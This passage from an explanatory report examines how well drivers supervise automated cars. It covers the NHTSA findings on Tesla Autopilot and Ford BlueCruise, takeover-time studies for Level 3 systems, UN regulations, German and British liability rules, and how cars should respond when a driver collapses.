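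Many of these drivers therefore had more time than the safety driver in Tempe would have had if she had been watching. However, the sample includes only crashes, not cases where drivers noticed a failure and took over, so it cannot be used to calculate the share of failures that drivers miss.

The 111 crashes after drivers unintentionally switched off Autopilot's steering are the clearest evidence of mode confusion. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autopilot stopped steering but the cruise control stayed on. The car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane while the driver apparently still believed Autopilot was steering. In 43 of the 55 cases that NHTSA studied closely, the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

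When the driver turned the wheel, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. Other Level 2 systems that NHTSA tested paused their steering and resumed it afterwards. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining a weak check on the driver with a system that operated so freely. It also criticised the name "Autopilot", since other carmakers favour words such as "assist".

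That conclusion does not rest on a comparison of crash counts, which would have been unfair because Tesla receives automatic reports from its cars, while most rivals wait for customers to make a claim. Tesla's data also have gaps. Tesla mostly receives reports of crashes in which an airbag or similar device fires, and an airbag fires in only 18% of crashes reported to the US police. Nobody can derive a reliable crash rate for Autopilot from these figures.

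In December 2023 Tesla recalled all of its roughly two million cars with Autopilot to update the software. The update made warnings more prominent and added checks on drivers who used the steering feature away from controlled-access highways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would lose access to the feature, according to the recall text that Teslarati quotes.

Four months later NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of the same three types in updated cars, and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that, in one test condition, the regulator could find no difference in when the warnings began under the old and new software.

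By January 2026 nearly 99% of the recalled cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The regulator does not appear to have announced whether the update works. It is also investigating Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, which the driver must supervise too. In March 2026 it upgraded that investigation, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles, to the stage that usually precedes a recall, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

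### Ford BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise, launched in 2021, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways while a camera checks where they are looking. This makes it a test of whether better monitoring solves the problem. In 2024, two cars using it hit stopped vehicles in fatal crashes, and NHTSA opened an investigation that was still open in February 2026.

The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* counts 32 crashes since 2021, three of them fatal, in which Ford suspected its driving technology was on. The regulator has also received more than 2,000 driver reports of problems with BlueCruise. According to Jacobs, Ford says only about three dozen of those reports involved crashes and that nine happened in hands-free mode.

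Above 62 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control is designed not to respond to stationary objects, because bridges and roadside signs would otherwise trigger needless braking. Automatic emergency braking may still act, but at that speed or in poor light it may be too late. The driver therefore has the very difficult task of spotting a stopped car on a fast road, perhaps at night, after many miles in which the system has handled every moving car ahead.

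Ford improved the displays and warning messages before launch, and says neither customer feedback nor its own research since then shows that drivers find the system confusing. It also says the technology is safer than unassisted driving "if drivers pay attention", and cites more than half a billion miles of use. Those miles were on highways, where crashes are rarer than in towns, so the right comparison is with ordinary driving on the same roads. A bigger weakness in Ford's case is the condition that drivers pay attention, since the investigation is partly about whether they do.

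### What keeps a driver watching

Steering-wheel sensors are the weakest remedy because they check drivers' hands rather than their attention. In the early Autopilot cases, emergency vehicles would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact, and many drivers had their hands on the wheel but did nothing, according to Fortune (2022). The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* describes 11 such crashes in which the driver took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds. Four of the cars had given no attention warning. NHTSA later found the same pattern in the larger sample. The drivers crashed despite having met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged.

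A camera that tracks the driver's gaze comes closer to measuring attention. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed one that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

The chime alone might not have saved Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that a driver had to brake fully about two seconds before impact. The driver's last glance down began six seconds before impact, so a chime three seconds into it would have left about one second to look up, understand the scene and brake. But the driver had looked down for three seconds or longer seven times in the final three minutes, and the 26.5-second glance came more than 20 minutes before the crash. The system could have corrected the driver many times before the last glance, and a supervisor who read the reports promptly could have ended the trip.

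A driver who is looking at a hazard may still not respond. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, a test-track study from 2018, Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a car with very reliable driver assistance. Eventually the car failed to react to a stationary car or a rubbish bag in its lane. Despite instructions about the system's limits and reminders to watch the road, 21 drivers crashed while looking at the object. They apparently expected the car to deal with it, and a gaze camera cannot detect that expectation. Some drivers also deliberately defeat systems that monitor their hands or eyes.

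Escalating warnings, which grow louder or more urgent until the driver responds, depend on the same sensors and take time. In 50 of the 109 Autopilot crashes with measured sightlines, the hazard was visible for less than five seconds, so a warning sequence that began only after a long glance away could easily finish too late. Drivers may also not notice or understand a warning, as Ford's early trials showed.

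A lockout temporarily bars an inattentive driver from using the system, which gives drivers a reason to watch the road before anything goes wrong. Tesla's recall included one, and 20 crashes were reported afterwards. Those reports are not enough to judge the lockout, because nobody has published how many crashes it prevented or whether the drivers who crashed had received earlier warnings. A lockout fails if the sensors cannot recognise inattention or if the driver's first lapse causes a crash.

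Employers, unlike carmakers, can limit drivers' hours. Uber had allowed up to ten hours of driving, but after the crash in Tempe it set a limit of four hours per shift in the driver's seat, with a compulsory break after two. This should reduce fatigue, but it probably would not have prevented the crash, because the driver had been at work in the car for about 45 minutes and the NTSB found no evidence that she was tired.

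A second person in the car looks more promising. That person can spot hazards and make it awkward for the driver to watch television. Fortune (2019) reports that General Motors' Cruise used two people when Uber had cut back to one. But a second person does not necessarily watch the road. Uber's original crew included a passenger who recorded events on a laptop. When the company went back to two people, it told the passenger to monitor the road and the system as well. The NTSB said this change and the new camera began to address the problem, but it had no trial results.

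For owners, a gaze camera backed by a lockout is the best of these options. A test fleet should add a second person and a supervisor who acts on the camera's reports. There are few direct comparisons, so this ranking is based mostly on crashes and on how each measure works. None of the measures makes it safe to rely on the driver alone in the final two seconds. Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response for failures that develop that quickly. She wrote that the process should not be built if no such response was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

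The Volvo in Tempe left the factory with such a response, but Uber's system disabled the car's emergency braking whenever it was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked, assuming ideal sensors and no action by the driver. The emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber solved the interference problem and left Volvo's braking on when it resumed testing in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph. Emergency braking has less time to work at highway speeds, so the supervising driver still has to see the stopped car early.

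## Asking the driver to take over

A Level 3 system watches the road for hazards such as a stopped car, so the driver may watch a film or answer messages until the car issues a takeover request. The driver must then resume driving in a traffic situation that developed while they were looking elsewhere.

The time budget runs from the car's request until the driver must be in control. Takeover time runs from the request, or from the critical event if there is no request, until the driver first acts on the controls. A handover can go wrong even when the driver acts within the time budget, because they still have to get the car past the hazard.

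### From the signal to a steady car

Suppose a driver is reading on a tablet at 110 km/h when the car detects a lane closure ahead. The driver then has to:

1. perceive the signal
2. stop reading and put the tablet down
3. look at the road and the mirrors
4. understand which lane is closed and where the other cars are
5. decide whether to brake or change lanes
6. act on the wheel or the pedals
7. stabilise the car at a suitable speed in the right lane.

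The steps overlap, since the hands can move while the eyes are still searching. Putting the tablet down may be the slowest of the early steps. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which moving the arms from another task back to the wheel took longer than perceiving and processing the signal.

Takeover time usually ends at step 6, when the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Some researchers stop measuring earlier, when the driver's hands reach the wheel or press a button, so figures from different studies may not be comparable.

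No version of takeover time covers step 7, so researchers measure takeover quality separately, for example by how close the car came to a collision, how hard the driver braked and how sharply they steered. A driver who looks, waits for a gap and changes lanes after four seconds has made a better takeover than one who swerves after 1.5 seconds without checking the mirrors, even though the first driver's takeover time is longer.

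The speed and quality of a takeover seem to depend on different abilities. Liang and colleagues used machine-learning models to predict both from data on 466 simulated takeovers. Drivers with better situation awareness responded faster, while quality depended more on spare capacity, meaning the driver's ability minus the demands of the situation. A driver can therefore understand what is happening and still handle the car badly because the situation is too demanding.

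### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, most of them published after 2014. They collected 520 mean takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Each mean covers a group of drivers in one experimental condition, although later papers sometimes describe the means as individual takeovers. The longest comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it is weak evidence of how fast they could have acted.

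They analysed the data in three ways. First, they compared pairs of conditions within the same study, such as driving with and without a handheld device, which is the best way to isolate a cause. Second, they looked for correlations across all the studies. This uses far more data but mixes up conditions that tend to occur together. For instance, older participants were more often in the expensive simulators. Third, they used a mixed-effects model to estimate the effect of each factor while allowing each study its own baseline.

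The table shows results from the first and third methods. The model's starting point is an urgent request with a sound, made to a driver doing a visual task without holding anything. The predicted mean for that case is 2.15 seconds.

| Change | Average difference within studies | Prediction of the model |
|---|---|---|
| More time available, or less urgency | 1.35 s slower | From 2.15 to 3.43 s |
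| Holding a device | 1.33 s slower | From 2.15 to 2.71 s |
| Doing a visual task with free hands | 0.29 s slower | From 1.95 to 2.15 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster | Not included |
| Sound instead of a display alone | 1.41 s faster | From 2.66 to 2.15 s |
| Vibration instead of a display alone | 1.41 s faster | From 2.15 to 1.80 s when added to sound |
| Other traffic to take into account | 0.49 s slower | From 2.15 to 2.58 s |
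| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower | Not included |

The within-study figures for sound, vibration, traffic and closed eyes are less certain than the others because each comes from five or fewer studies. The finding on handheld devices is more certain because all three methods support it. The model gives a smaller increase in seconds partly because it estimates the effect as a percentage. Holding a device adds about a quarter to the takeover time, which is only a small number of seconds when the situation is so urgent that everyone takes over quickly.

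One earlier takeover in the same experiment made drivers a second faster. Since 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people more than once, their averages may understate how long car owners would take. An owner who has not had a takeover request for months is more like a participant on their first attempt than on their fifth.

Age had no consistent effect, which is surprising because reactions slow with age. Older drivers may compensate by taking over promptly even when there is no hurry, or by getting less absorbed in other tasks. The studies included few people over 80.

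A later meta-regression by Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis covers 51 studies, according to NRSO, the road safety observatory at the National Technical University of Athens. Like the earlier researchers, they found that drivers respond 65% faster when there is a takeover request and 1.8% more slowly for each extra second in the time budget. But they found that takeover times were 37% longer with urgent requests and shorter in busier traffic, while Zhang and colleagues found the opposite in both cases. The studies may define urgency differently, or busy roads may appear more often in experiments that differ in other ways. Until researchers resolve this, designers should not assume that drivers will respond faster or slower in heavy traffic.

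The largest recent review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), also found no consensus on a takeover time for general use. It examined 100 papers and identified 23 factors that affect takeover time. It cites an analysis of 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, where the average was 1.14 seconds, less than half the average that Zhang and colleagues found. Drivers in real cars may be quicker because the danger is real. However, these were test cars, and their drivers were employees whose job was to watch the road, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly a customer watching a film would take over.

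### Why more time makes drivers slower

Drivers do not always take over as fast as they can. When they have time, they check the mirrors, sit up properly and look for a gap in traffic before touching the controls. Zhang and colleagues explain this as a difference between drivers' ability to respond quickly and their motivation to do so, and argue that a low average takeover time need not be a design goal.

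In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, tabulated in the 100-paper review, drivers with a time budget of 3 seconds took over in 2.07 seconds on average. With 7 seconds they took 2.98, with 11 they took 3.47 and with 15 they took 3.08. Raising the budget from 3 to 15 seconds therefore added only about one second to the takeover time, which left the average driver about 12 seconds for the manoeuvre instead of less than one. Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times went with harsher braking and steering, more wandering in the lane and moderately more crashes.

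The takeover buffer is the time left after the driver has taken control. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports a simulator experiment in which 57 drivers each took over nine times at 100 km/h, always seven seconds before they would have hit a crashed vehicle. Nobody crashed, but in denser traffic the drivers braked harder, came closer to a collision and felt less safe. They generally wanted more than seven seconds. This appears to be the same experiment as the one on situation awareness, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

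Results were best when the buffer was five to six seconds, and Liang and colleagues suggest this as the ideal range, but their experiment supports it only weakly. The budget was always seven seconds, so only drivers who reacted within about two seconds had a buffer that long. They may have done well because they were more skilled or the scene was easier, rather than because they had more time. The experiment also could not show that longer buffers bring no benefit, since no driver could have had more than seven seconds. In another study, Li and colleagues varied the buffer directly, from three to six seconds, and their drivers liked four seconds best.

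The budgets that other researchers recommend have a similar problem. The 100-paper review lists eleven experiments with recommendations between 5 and 15 seconds. In eight of them, the researchers recommended a budget at least as long as the longest they had tested. Most of these experiments could therefore show that a short budget was too short, but not when more time stops helping.

A time budget can probably also be too long. A driver who looks up after an early request and sees an empty road may treat it as a false alarm and go back to watching a film. The experiment that tested the widest range, from 3 to 60 seconds, concluded that 10 seconds was acceptable, while in another study older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. The review proposes that outcomes first improve as the budget grows and then worsen. The evidence for the improvement is much stronger than the evidence for the decline,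 most of which concerns comfort and efficiency rather than crashes.

### The drivers an average hides

Crashes depend on the slowest drivers, and takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. A ten-second budget is therefore less generous than an average takeover time of under three seconds makes it look.

A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, has this shape. If the median takeover time is 3 seconds and the standard deviation is 0.5 on the log scale, about 4.5% of drivers need more than 7 seconds. These values are illustrative, not measurements. The natural logarithm of 7/3 is 0.847, and dividing it by 0.5 puts 7 seconds 1.69 standard deviations above the median, a point that about 4.5% of a bell curve lies beyond. For 10 seconds, the same calculation gives 2.41 standard deviations and 0.8%.

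Out of 1,000 requests, 45 drivers would miss a seven-second budget and eight would miss a ten-second one. If the log standard deviation were 0.7 instead of 0.5, with the same median, 43 would miss the ten-second budget. The median takeover time alone would not show this difference.

These figures include only drivers who do not touch the controls in time. If the manoeuvre itself takes another five seconds, a driver given ten seconds has to act within the first five, and under the original assumptions about 15% would not.

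Published averages may also leave out the worst cases. Zhang and colleagues note that the mean is too low because it excludes drivers who never responded. They warn against using their results to set a safe time budget. Researchers would need to publish individual times for that. Where the average was longer, the times were usually more spread out too, so a handheld phone probably delays the slowest drivers by more than the difference in averages suggests.

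### What simulators cannot show

Only five of the 129 studies took place in real cars. A simulator lets researchers put a crashed lorry in front of a distracted driver, which would be too dangerous on a motorway. But the driver knows the lorry cannot hurt anyone, so they may respond less urgently or take risks they would avoid on the road.

Participants are also better prepared than customers. In the Delft experiment, they heard how the system worked, practised for ten minutes and then waited only 30 to 60 seconds for each request. They all knew a request was coming, and none had been watching a film for an hour. Simulator sessions can be longer, but they cannot easily reproduce the trust that drivers build up over a year of trips without trouble.

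The researchers left 16 of the 513 takeovers out of the analysis because the driver had either acted before the request or forgotten to press the button that changed the driving mode. That is reasonable for measuring response times, but the drivers who forgot the button may be the most interesting ones in the sample to a carmaker.

Simulators are more reliable for comparing designs than for predicting how long drivers will need to take over on the road. If a sound works better than a silent display in dozens of laboratories, it probably does in a car too. It is much less certain whether the average customer needs 2.7 seconds or 4.

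### Designing the request

The first design choice is when to ask, which is limited by how far ahead the car can identify obstacles. A car at 130 km/h covers about 361 metres in ten seconds, farther than its sensors can reliably identify every stationary obstacle. At 60 km/h it covers 167 metres, which is one reason the first Level 3 systems worked only in slow traffic. A car can gain time by slowing down as it asks. If it brakes gently from 130 km/h, at 2 metres per second squared, it covers 261 metres in ten seconds.

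A car can identify the end of a mapped route kilometres in advance, so it can give the driver a minute's notice and avoid an urgent takeover. This is harder when the map doesn't show the problem, such as a new lane closure or a crash. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and messages from other vehicles rather than new kinds of warning signal, which they expect to save little time.

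The signal still has to reach a driver who is not looking at the dashboard, so a display alone is not enough. In an experiment by Yoon and colleagues, drivers who were watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual request alone, 1.97 when a sound accompanied it and 1.88 when a vibration did. With all three they took 1.95 seconds, no better than with two. A sensible design would use both sound and vibration, in case loud music or a thick coat blocks one of them, and show the reason for the request on the display.

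The content of a takeover request may affect how well the driver takes over more than how quickly. Requests that indicate where the hazard is did not shorten average takeover times in the studies that Zhang and colleagues compared, but they may still help the driver look in the right direction first. A short message such as "lane closed, move left" would save part of steps 4 and 5, but if the car has misread the scene, the message could send the driver the wrong way.

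A car can also request a takeover in two stages. The first signal prompts the driver to stop their other activity and look up, and the second prompts them to take control. This suits situations the car can predict, since it separates the slow steps from the urgent ones. The gap between the signals has to be the right length. Liang and colleagues cite a study in which drivers preferred a gap of seven seconds and, after nine, turned more of their attention back to their other task.

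The last choice is whether the time budget should be fixed or adaptive. An adaptive system would predict how long this driver will need in this situation, perhaps using a camera that shows a phone in their hand, and then add a buffer. Liang and colleagues propose a buffer of 6.35 seconds if the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. A driver predicted to need 2 seconds would get 8.35 seconds, and one predicted to need 4 seconds would get 9.30.

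The principle is sound, but around the three-second mark the rule gives slower drivers less time than faster ones. A driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds gets a budget of 9.35 seconds, while one with a predicted time of 3.2 seconds gets only 8.50. In a calculation, the rule's budgets were on average 13% closer than a fixed seven seconds to the budgets drivers said they wanted. But those drivers mostly wanted more than seven seconds, so almost any longer budget would have come closer, and a fixed nine seconds would have been a fairer comparison. No driver has yet tried the adaptive system. Until someone tests it, a generous fixed minimum is safer, with extra time whenever the car can predict the need.

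### What the UN rules require

UN Regulation 157 is the main international standard for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules on changing lanes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2021).

The regulation requires a takeover request, which it calls a transition demand, in three kinds of situation. For a planned event, such as the end of the permitted road, the car must issue the demand early enough that it could still stop before the event if the driver did nothing. For an unplanned event, such as unexpected roadworks, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event. It must also issue one immediately if a fault affects the system.

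After the demand begins, the car has to keep driving and must not switch itself off, though it may slow down. Within four seconds, it has to escalate the warning to include one that the driver can feel. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began, unless there is a severe failure.

At a steady 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in the ten seconds required by the planned-event rule. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the usual limit for the manoeuvre, takes another 163 metres. The car therefore needs information about the event some 524 metres in advance, or it must slow down sooner.

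The regulation makes the car responsible for avoiding collisions during the ten-second handover, with emergency braking if necessary, although people often describe those seconds as the time in which the driver must save the car. In most simulator studies, the car hits the obstacle if the participant does nothing. Those simulated cars are therefore more dangerous than the ones the regulation permits, provided that the real system detects the obstacle.

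Another advantage of built-in screens is that the car can interrupt them. According to the introduction to the regulation, which MarkLines reproduces, the car must suspend any film or game on its own displays as soon as it issues a transition demand. It cannot do that on a phone in the driver's hand. Zhang and colleagues also advise against handheld tasks wherever a takeover may be urgent, and suggest a mounted display instead.

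A broader standard is coming for automated driving systems in general, including driverless ones. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted it on 24 June 2026. More than half of the 62 parties to the relevant 1958 agreement voted, all in favour, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United States, Canada and China voted for matching rules under a separate 1998 agreement.

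The version under the 1958 agreement, draft Regulation 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

The new rules distinguish features that need a "fallback user", a person who must take over on request, from those that do not. For the first kind, the system must check that the person is ready before handing over control, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle cybersecurity supplier AUTOCRYPT. If nobody is available or nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state. The readiness check is an improvement because a driver can have a hand on the wheel without having looked at the road.

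Regulation 157 will remain for now. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt a lane-keeping system from the regulation once an authority has approved that system under the new rules. Carmakers would then have two routes to approval, and a buyer or regulator would need to check which one the carmaker had used for a particular car.

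Draft guidance to the new rules also covers instructions from police officers and others who direct traffic. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a feature with a fallback user could respond to these instructions by transferring control to that user. This is convenient for the developer because software handles hand signals badly. But a driver who has just looked up may have to work out at once what an officer wants, so the car should slow down well before asking the driver to take over.

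### Who is responsible during the handover

Under UN Regulation 171 (EUR-Lex), drivers remain responsible when they use driver assistance, because these systems do not completely take over the driving. At Level 3, responsibility can shift within a few seconds, and Germany and Britain have different rules for when it does.

Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2017, a driver may turn away from the traffic while the automated system is on, but must stay alert enough to notice a request to take over and must then do so "without undue delay". The same duty applies, even without a request, if obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer work as intended. Continuous honking from other cars might count as such a circumstance. The person who switched the system on legally remains the driver throughout.

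The Act does not define undue delay in seconds, so after a crash a court would have to judge whether the driver acted soon enough. The car must record when control passed between the driver and the system and when the system requested a takeover, so the court would at least know the timing. The injured person does not have to wait for that judgement, because the vehicle's registered keeper is liable regardless of fault. The keeper's insurer pays and may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer if the system was defective. Drivers can avoid civil liability themselves if they show that they were not at fault.

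Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a time limit instead. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives while an authorised system is in control. A transition demand starts a set period, and the immunity lasts until the user takes control or the period ends. After that the user has a driver's responsibilities again, even if they have not taken control. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

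A 2018 Act requires the insurer to pay the victims of a crash that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer.

A driver may not yet have reacted when the car crashes six seconds after a takeover request. In Britain, that driver is still immune from prosecution for the car's driving if the period for taking over is ten seconds. In Germany, a court might decide either way, depending on what the driver could see and hear. A driver who instead grabbed the wheel after two seconds and swerved into the next lane was in control under both countries' laws and has to answer for the swerve.

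The British rule is clearer, and drivers need to know their legal position before they start reading a book. As a side effect, though, the user who responds fastest loses protection first, which is another reason for carmakers to avoid signals that frighten people into grabbing the wheel. The period should be long enough for people to take over well, not just quickly.

### The case for skipping Level 3

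Some developers concluded that carmakers should not build such systems. Around 2013 Google let employees use an early motorway system on their own trips, and cameras recorded some of them napping, putting on make-up or using their phones at speed. John Krafcik, then the head of Waymo, said in 2017 that drivers found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them. Google dropped the idea and worked instead on cars that never need the driver. Ford also said at the time that it would skip Level 3.

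Google's employees had instructions to keep watching the road, so the episode is mainly evidence about supervision. But the argument also applies to Level 3, which permits the inattention that made those employees poor backups and then relies on drivers in the situations that are hardest for the software.

A more serious objection is that the software may miss a hazard, in which case the car issues no request and the driver may legally be watching a film. All the takeover times above start from a signal or a visible event, so they do not apply to a hazard that neither the car nor the driver has detected.

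Manufacturers reply that a system built to Regulation 157 does not depend on the driver taking over quickly. It keeps driving for at least ten seconds after an ordinary request, brakes in an emergency and stops if the driver does not respond. It also checks that the driver is awake and in the seat. Manufacturers can restrict the system to roads and speeds where it performs well, as Mercedes-Benz did with Drive Pilot. At Drive Pilot's launch, the company said it would accept responsibility if the system itself caused a crash. Drivers can also spend some of the trip on other things, which they are not supposed to do with Level 2 because they must keep watching the road.

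A Level 3 system that can handle the driving itself for ten seconds is probably safer than a hands-free Level 2 system whose driver has stopped watching. Ford seems to have changed its mind about Level 3, since it now plans a Level 3 system for 2028. But few people bought the early Level 3 systems, so there is too little crash data to show which kind is safer.

How much a system relies on the driver matters more than its automation level. If the car only stops and blocks a lane when the driver responds late, the delay is a nuisance and sometimes a danger to the traffic behind. If a late response leads to a collision, even eight drivers in 1,000 missing a ten-second budget, as in the invented distribution above, is far too many. An authority approving a Level 3 car should therefore ask the manufacturer to show what happens at top speed, with an obstacle in the lane, when the driver does nothing.

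## Responding when a driver or passenger falls ill

A driver who has fainted cannot respond to a takeover request, however much time the car allows. A driver having a stroke may hear the request but be unable to move the arm needed to steer. In either case, the car has to stop without the driver's help, and someone has to get a medical crew to it. Passengers in driverless cars also fall ill, often with nobody else on board to notice.

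### How often illness causes a crash

Hanna (2009), in *The Contribution of Medical Conditions to Passenger Vehicle Crashes*, estimated that medical emergencies led to crashes for about 20,000 US drivers a year, or 1.3% of the drivers in a national survey of crashes from 2005 to 2007. Seizures accounted for 35% of the emergencies, blackouts for 29% and diabetic reactions for 20%. The survey covered only crashes that happened between 6 a.m. and midnight and drew an ambulance response, and the estimate is scaled up from at most 138 investigated drivers.

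Other studies give very different shares of crashes caused by illness, mostly because they count different crashes. The German *Position paper: ability to drive in cerebrovascular diseases* attributes about 1.5 in 1,000 accidents to sudden symptoms. Japanese research cited in *Reality of traffic injuries attributable to preceding decreased level of consciousness* puts the share due to disease between 0.4% and 3.4%. In Finland, sudden illness was the immediate cause of 10.3% of fatal crashes, according to a report cited in *Factors Influencing Multi-vehicle Collisions Following Sudden Fatal Health Problems in Drivers* (Kataoka, Hitosugi and colleagues, 2025). The Finnish share may be high partly because some of these illnesses would have killed the driver even without a crash.

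According to *Causes of fatalities in motor vehicle occupants*, a heart attack, a stroke or a burst aortic aneurysm may give the driver enough warning to slow down or pull over, while a seizure or a faint may not. Seizures and blackouts made up nearly two thirds of the emergencies in Hanna's survey, so an automatic stop could help in many of these crashes. Most of the drivers apparently knew about their condition beforehand, and Hanna's main recommendation was that doctors teach patients the warning signs.

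Kataoka and colleagues reviewed Japanese autopsy records from 1998 to 2023 and found 70 drivers who had died of sudden illness at the wheel. Two drivers managed to stop, but the other 68 vehicles kept moving until they hit something, 25 of them at 40 km/h or more. Where the direction was known, 36 vehicles drifted right, towards oncoming traffic, 22 drifted left, towards the roadside, and seven went straight.

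A third of the vehicles that drifted right hit another vehicle, compared with four of the 22 that drifted left. Kataoka and colleagues recommend technology that moves the vehicle away from oncoming traffic and then stops it, and these counts support that. In their statistical model, drifting left was also far safer than going straight, but that result deserves little weight because only seven vehicles went straight, and just one of them hit another vehicle.

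### Detecting a driver who cannot respond

The car first has to distinguish a collapsed driver from one who is sitting still. It can check for steering input, closed eyes, a drooping head or a slumped body, but each of these signs can be misleading. A healthy driver using Level 3 automation may sit motionless while watching a film. In the Japanese autopsy cases, 17 of the 68 drivers were upright when help came and only three were leaning forward. The drivers may have shifted in the collision, but a system that checked only for a slumped body would probably miss some who had collapsed.

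*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires a Level 3 car to confirm at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If the car cannot confirm two, it must warn the driver at once. If the driver does not respond within 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request, and it may begin the minimal risk manoeuvre 10 seconds later.

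If a driver faints just after the car has confirmed both signs, and the manufacturer has used all the time the rules allow, the warning starts after 30 seconds, the takeover request after 45 and the manoeuvre after 55. At 130 km/h the car covers almost two kilometres before it begins to stop. It should drive safely over that distance, but nearly a minute has passed since the driver fainted, and the regulation sets no latest time for starting the manoeuvre. The rules permit an earlier response, and a good system would react sooner to closed eyes and a dropped head.

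A collapsing driver may also fall against the wheel or press a pedal. Under Regulation 157, steering input overrides the system only above a threshold of force and duration, which must account for whether the driver is attentive. Pressing the accelerator does not switch the system off unless the driver is also holding the wheel. These rules guard against the accidental switch-offs seen in the Autopilot crashes.

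### The minimal risk manoeuvre

When the manoeuvre begins, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared, which is firm braking but gentler than an emergency stop.

A car travelling at 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second) and braking at 4 metres per second squared takes about 9 seconds to stop. It covers about 163 metres in that time, which is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration (36.1² ÷ 8). From 60 km/h, the same braking takes just over 4 seconds and 35 metres.

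The car must stop where it reduces the risk most in the circumstances. This may be the hard shoulder, an emergency lane, the slowest lane or the lane it is already in. Any system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre. It signals each change with its indicators, then switches the hazard lights back on.

Reaching the shoulder takes longer than stopping in the lane. The car should normally wait three seconds before starting to change lanes. If it brakes at the full 4 metres per second squared from 130 km/h, it will have slowed to about 87 km/h by then, and traffic in the next lane may be going much faster. Braking at half that rate makes the merge safer, but the car then needs about 18 seconds and 326 metres to stop.

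Once the car has stopped, the system switches itself off. The hazard lights stay on, and the car cannot move away without manual input. This is a sensible precaution, but a driver who comes round confused after a seizure could still drive off by hand.

The rules for the manoeuvre do not cover calling for help or unlocking the doors. Cars sold in the European Union must already call the emergency services automatically after a serious crash, but Kataoka and colleagues point out that such a system does not operate if the car stops without a collision. A car that stops on the shoulder with an unconscious driver inside may therefore not call for help, and it looks like a breakdown to passing drivers.

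Even drivers who crash can wait a long time to be found. In the Japanese study, 14 of the 68 were found within ten minutes, but 11 waited more than half an hour. Faster help could save some of these people. Kataoka and colleagues cite a study in which eight of 17 patients who had a cardiac arrest at the wheel had a good outcome six months later.

Manufacturers should add an automatic emergency call that starts when the manoeuvre begins, or earlier if the signs of collapse are clear. The call should give the car's position and direction of travel, and open a voice line in case the driver can still speak. The doors should unlock once the car is stationary, so that the ambulance crew doesn't have to break a window. Unlocking carries some risk for a person lying unconscious in an unfamiliar place, but a locked door is the bigger problem because it could delay urgent treatment.

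### Cars with driver assistance

Level 2 cars have a similar emergency function under different rules. UN Regulation 171, in the text published by EUR-Lex, requires the car to activate a "Risk Mitigation Function" if the driver does not respond to increasingly urgent warnings. GlobalAutoRegs' *Description of Risk Mitigation Function (RMF)* defines this as an emergency function that steers the car for a limited time to bring it to a safe stop. If the car can change lanes by itself or with the driver's confirmation, the function must also be able to move it towards a slower or emergency lane on a highway, where this is possible and safe.

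If the driver is unconscious, the warning period is more dangerous at Level 2 than at Level 3, because a Level 2 car still needs someone to watch the road. At motorway speed, every ten seconds of warnings adds more than 300 metres of unsupervised driving. A Level 2 car should therefore start slowing down during the warnings.

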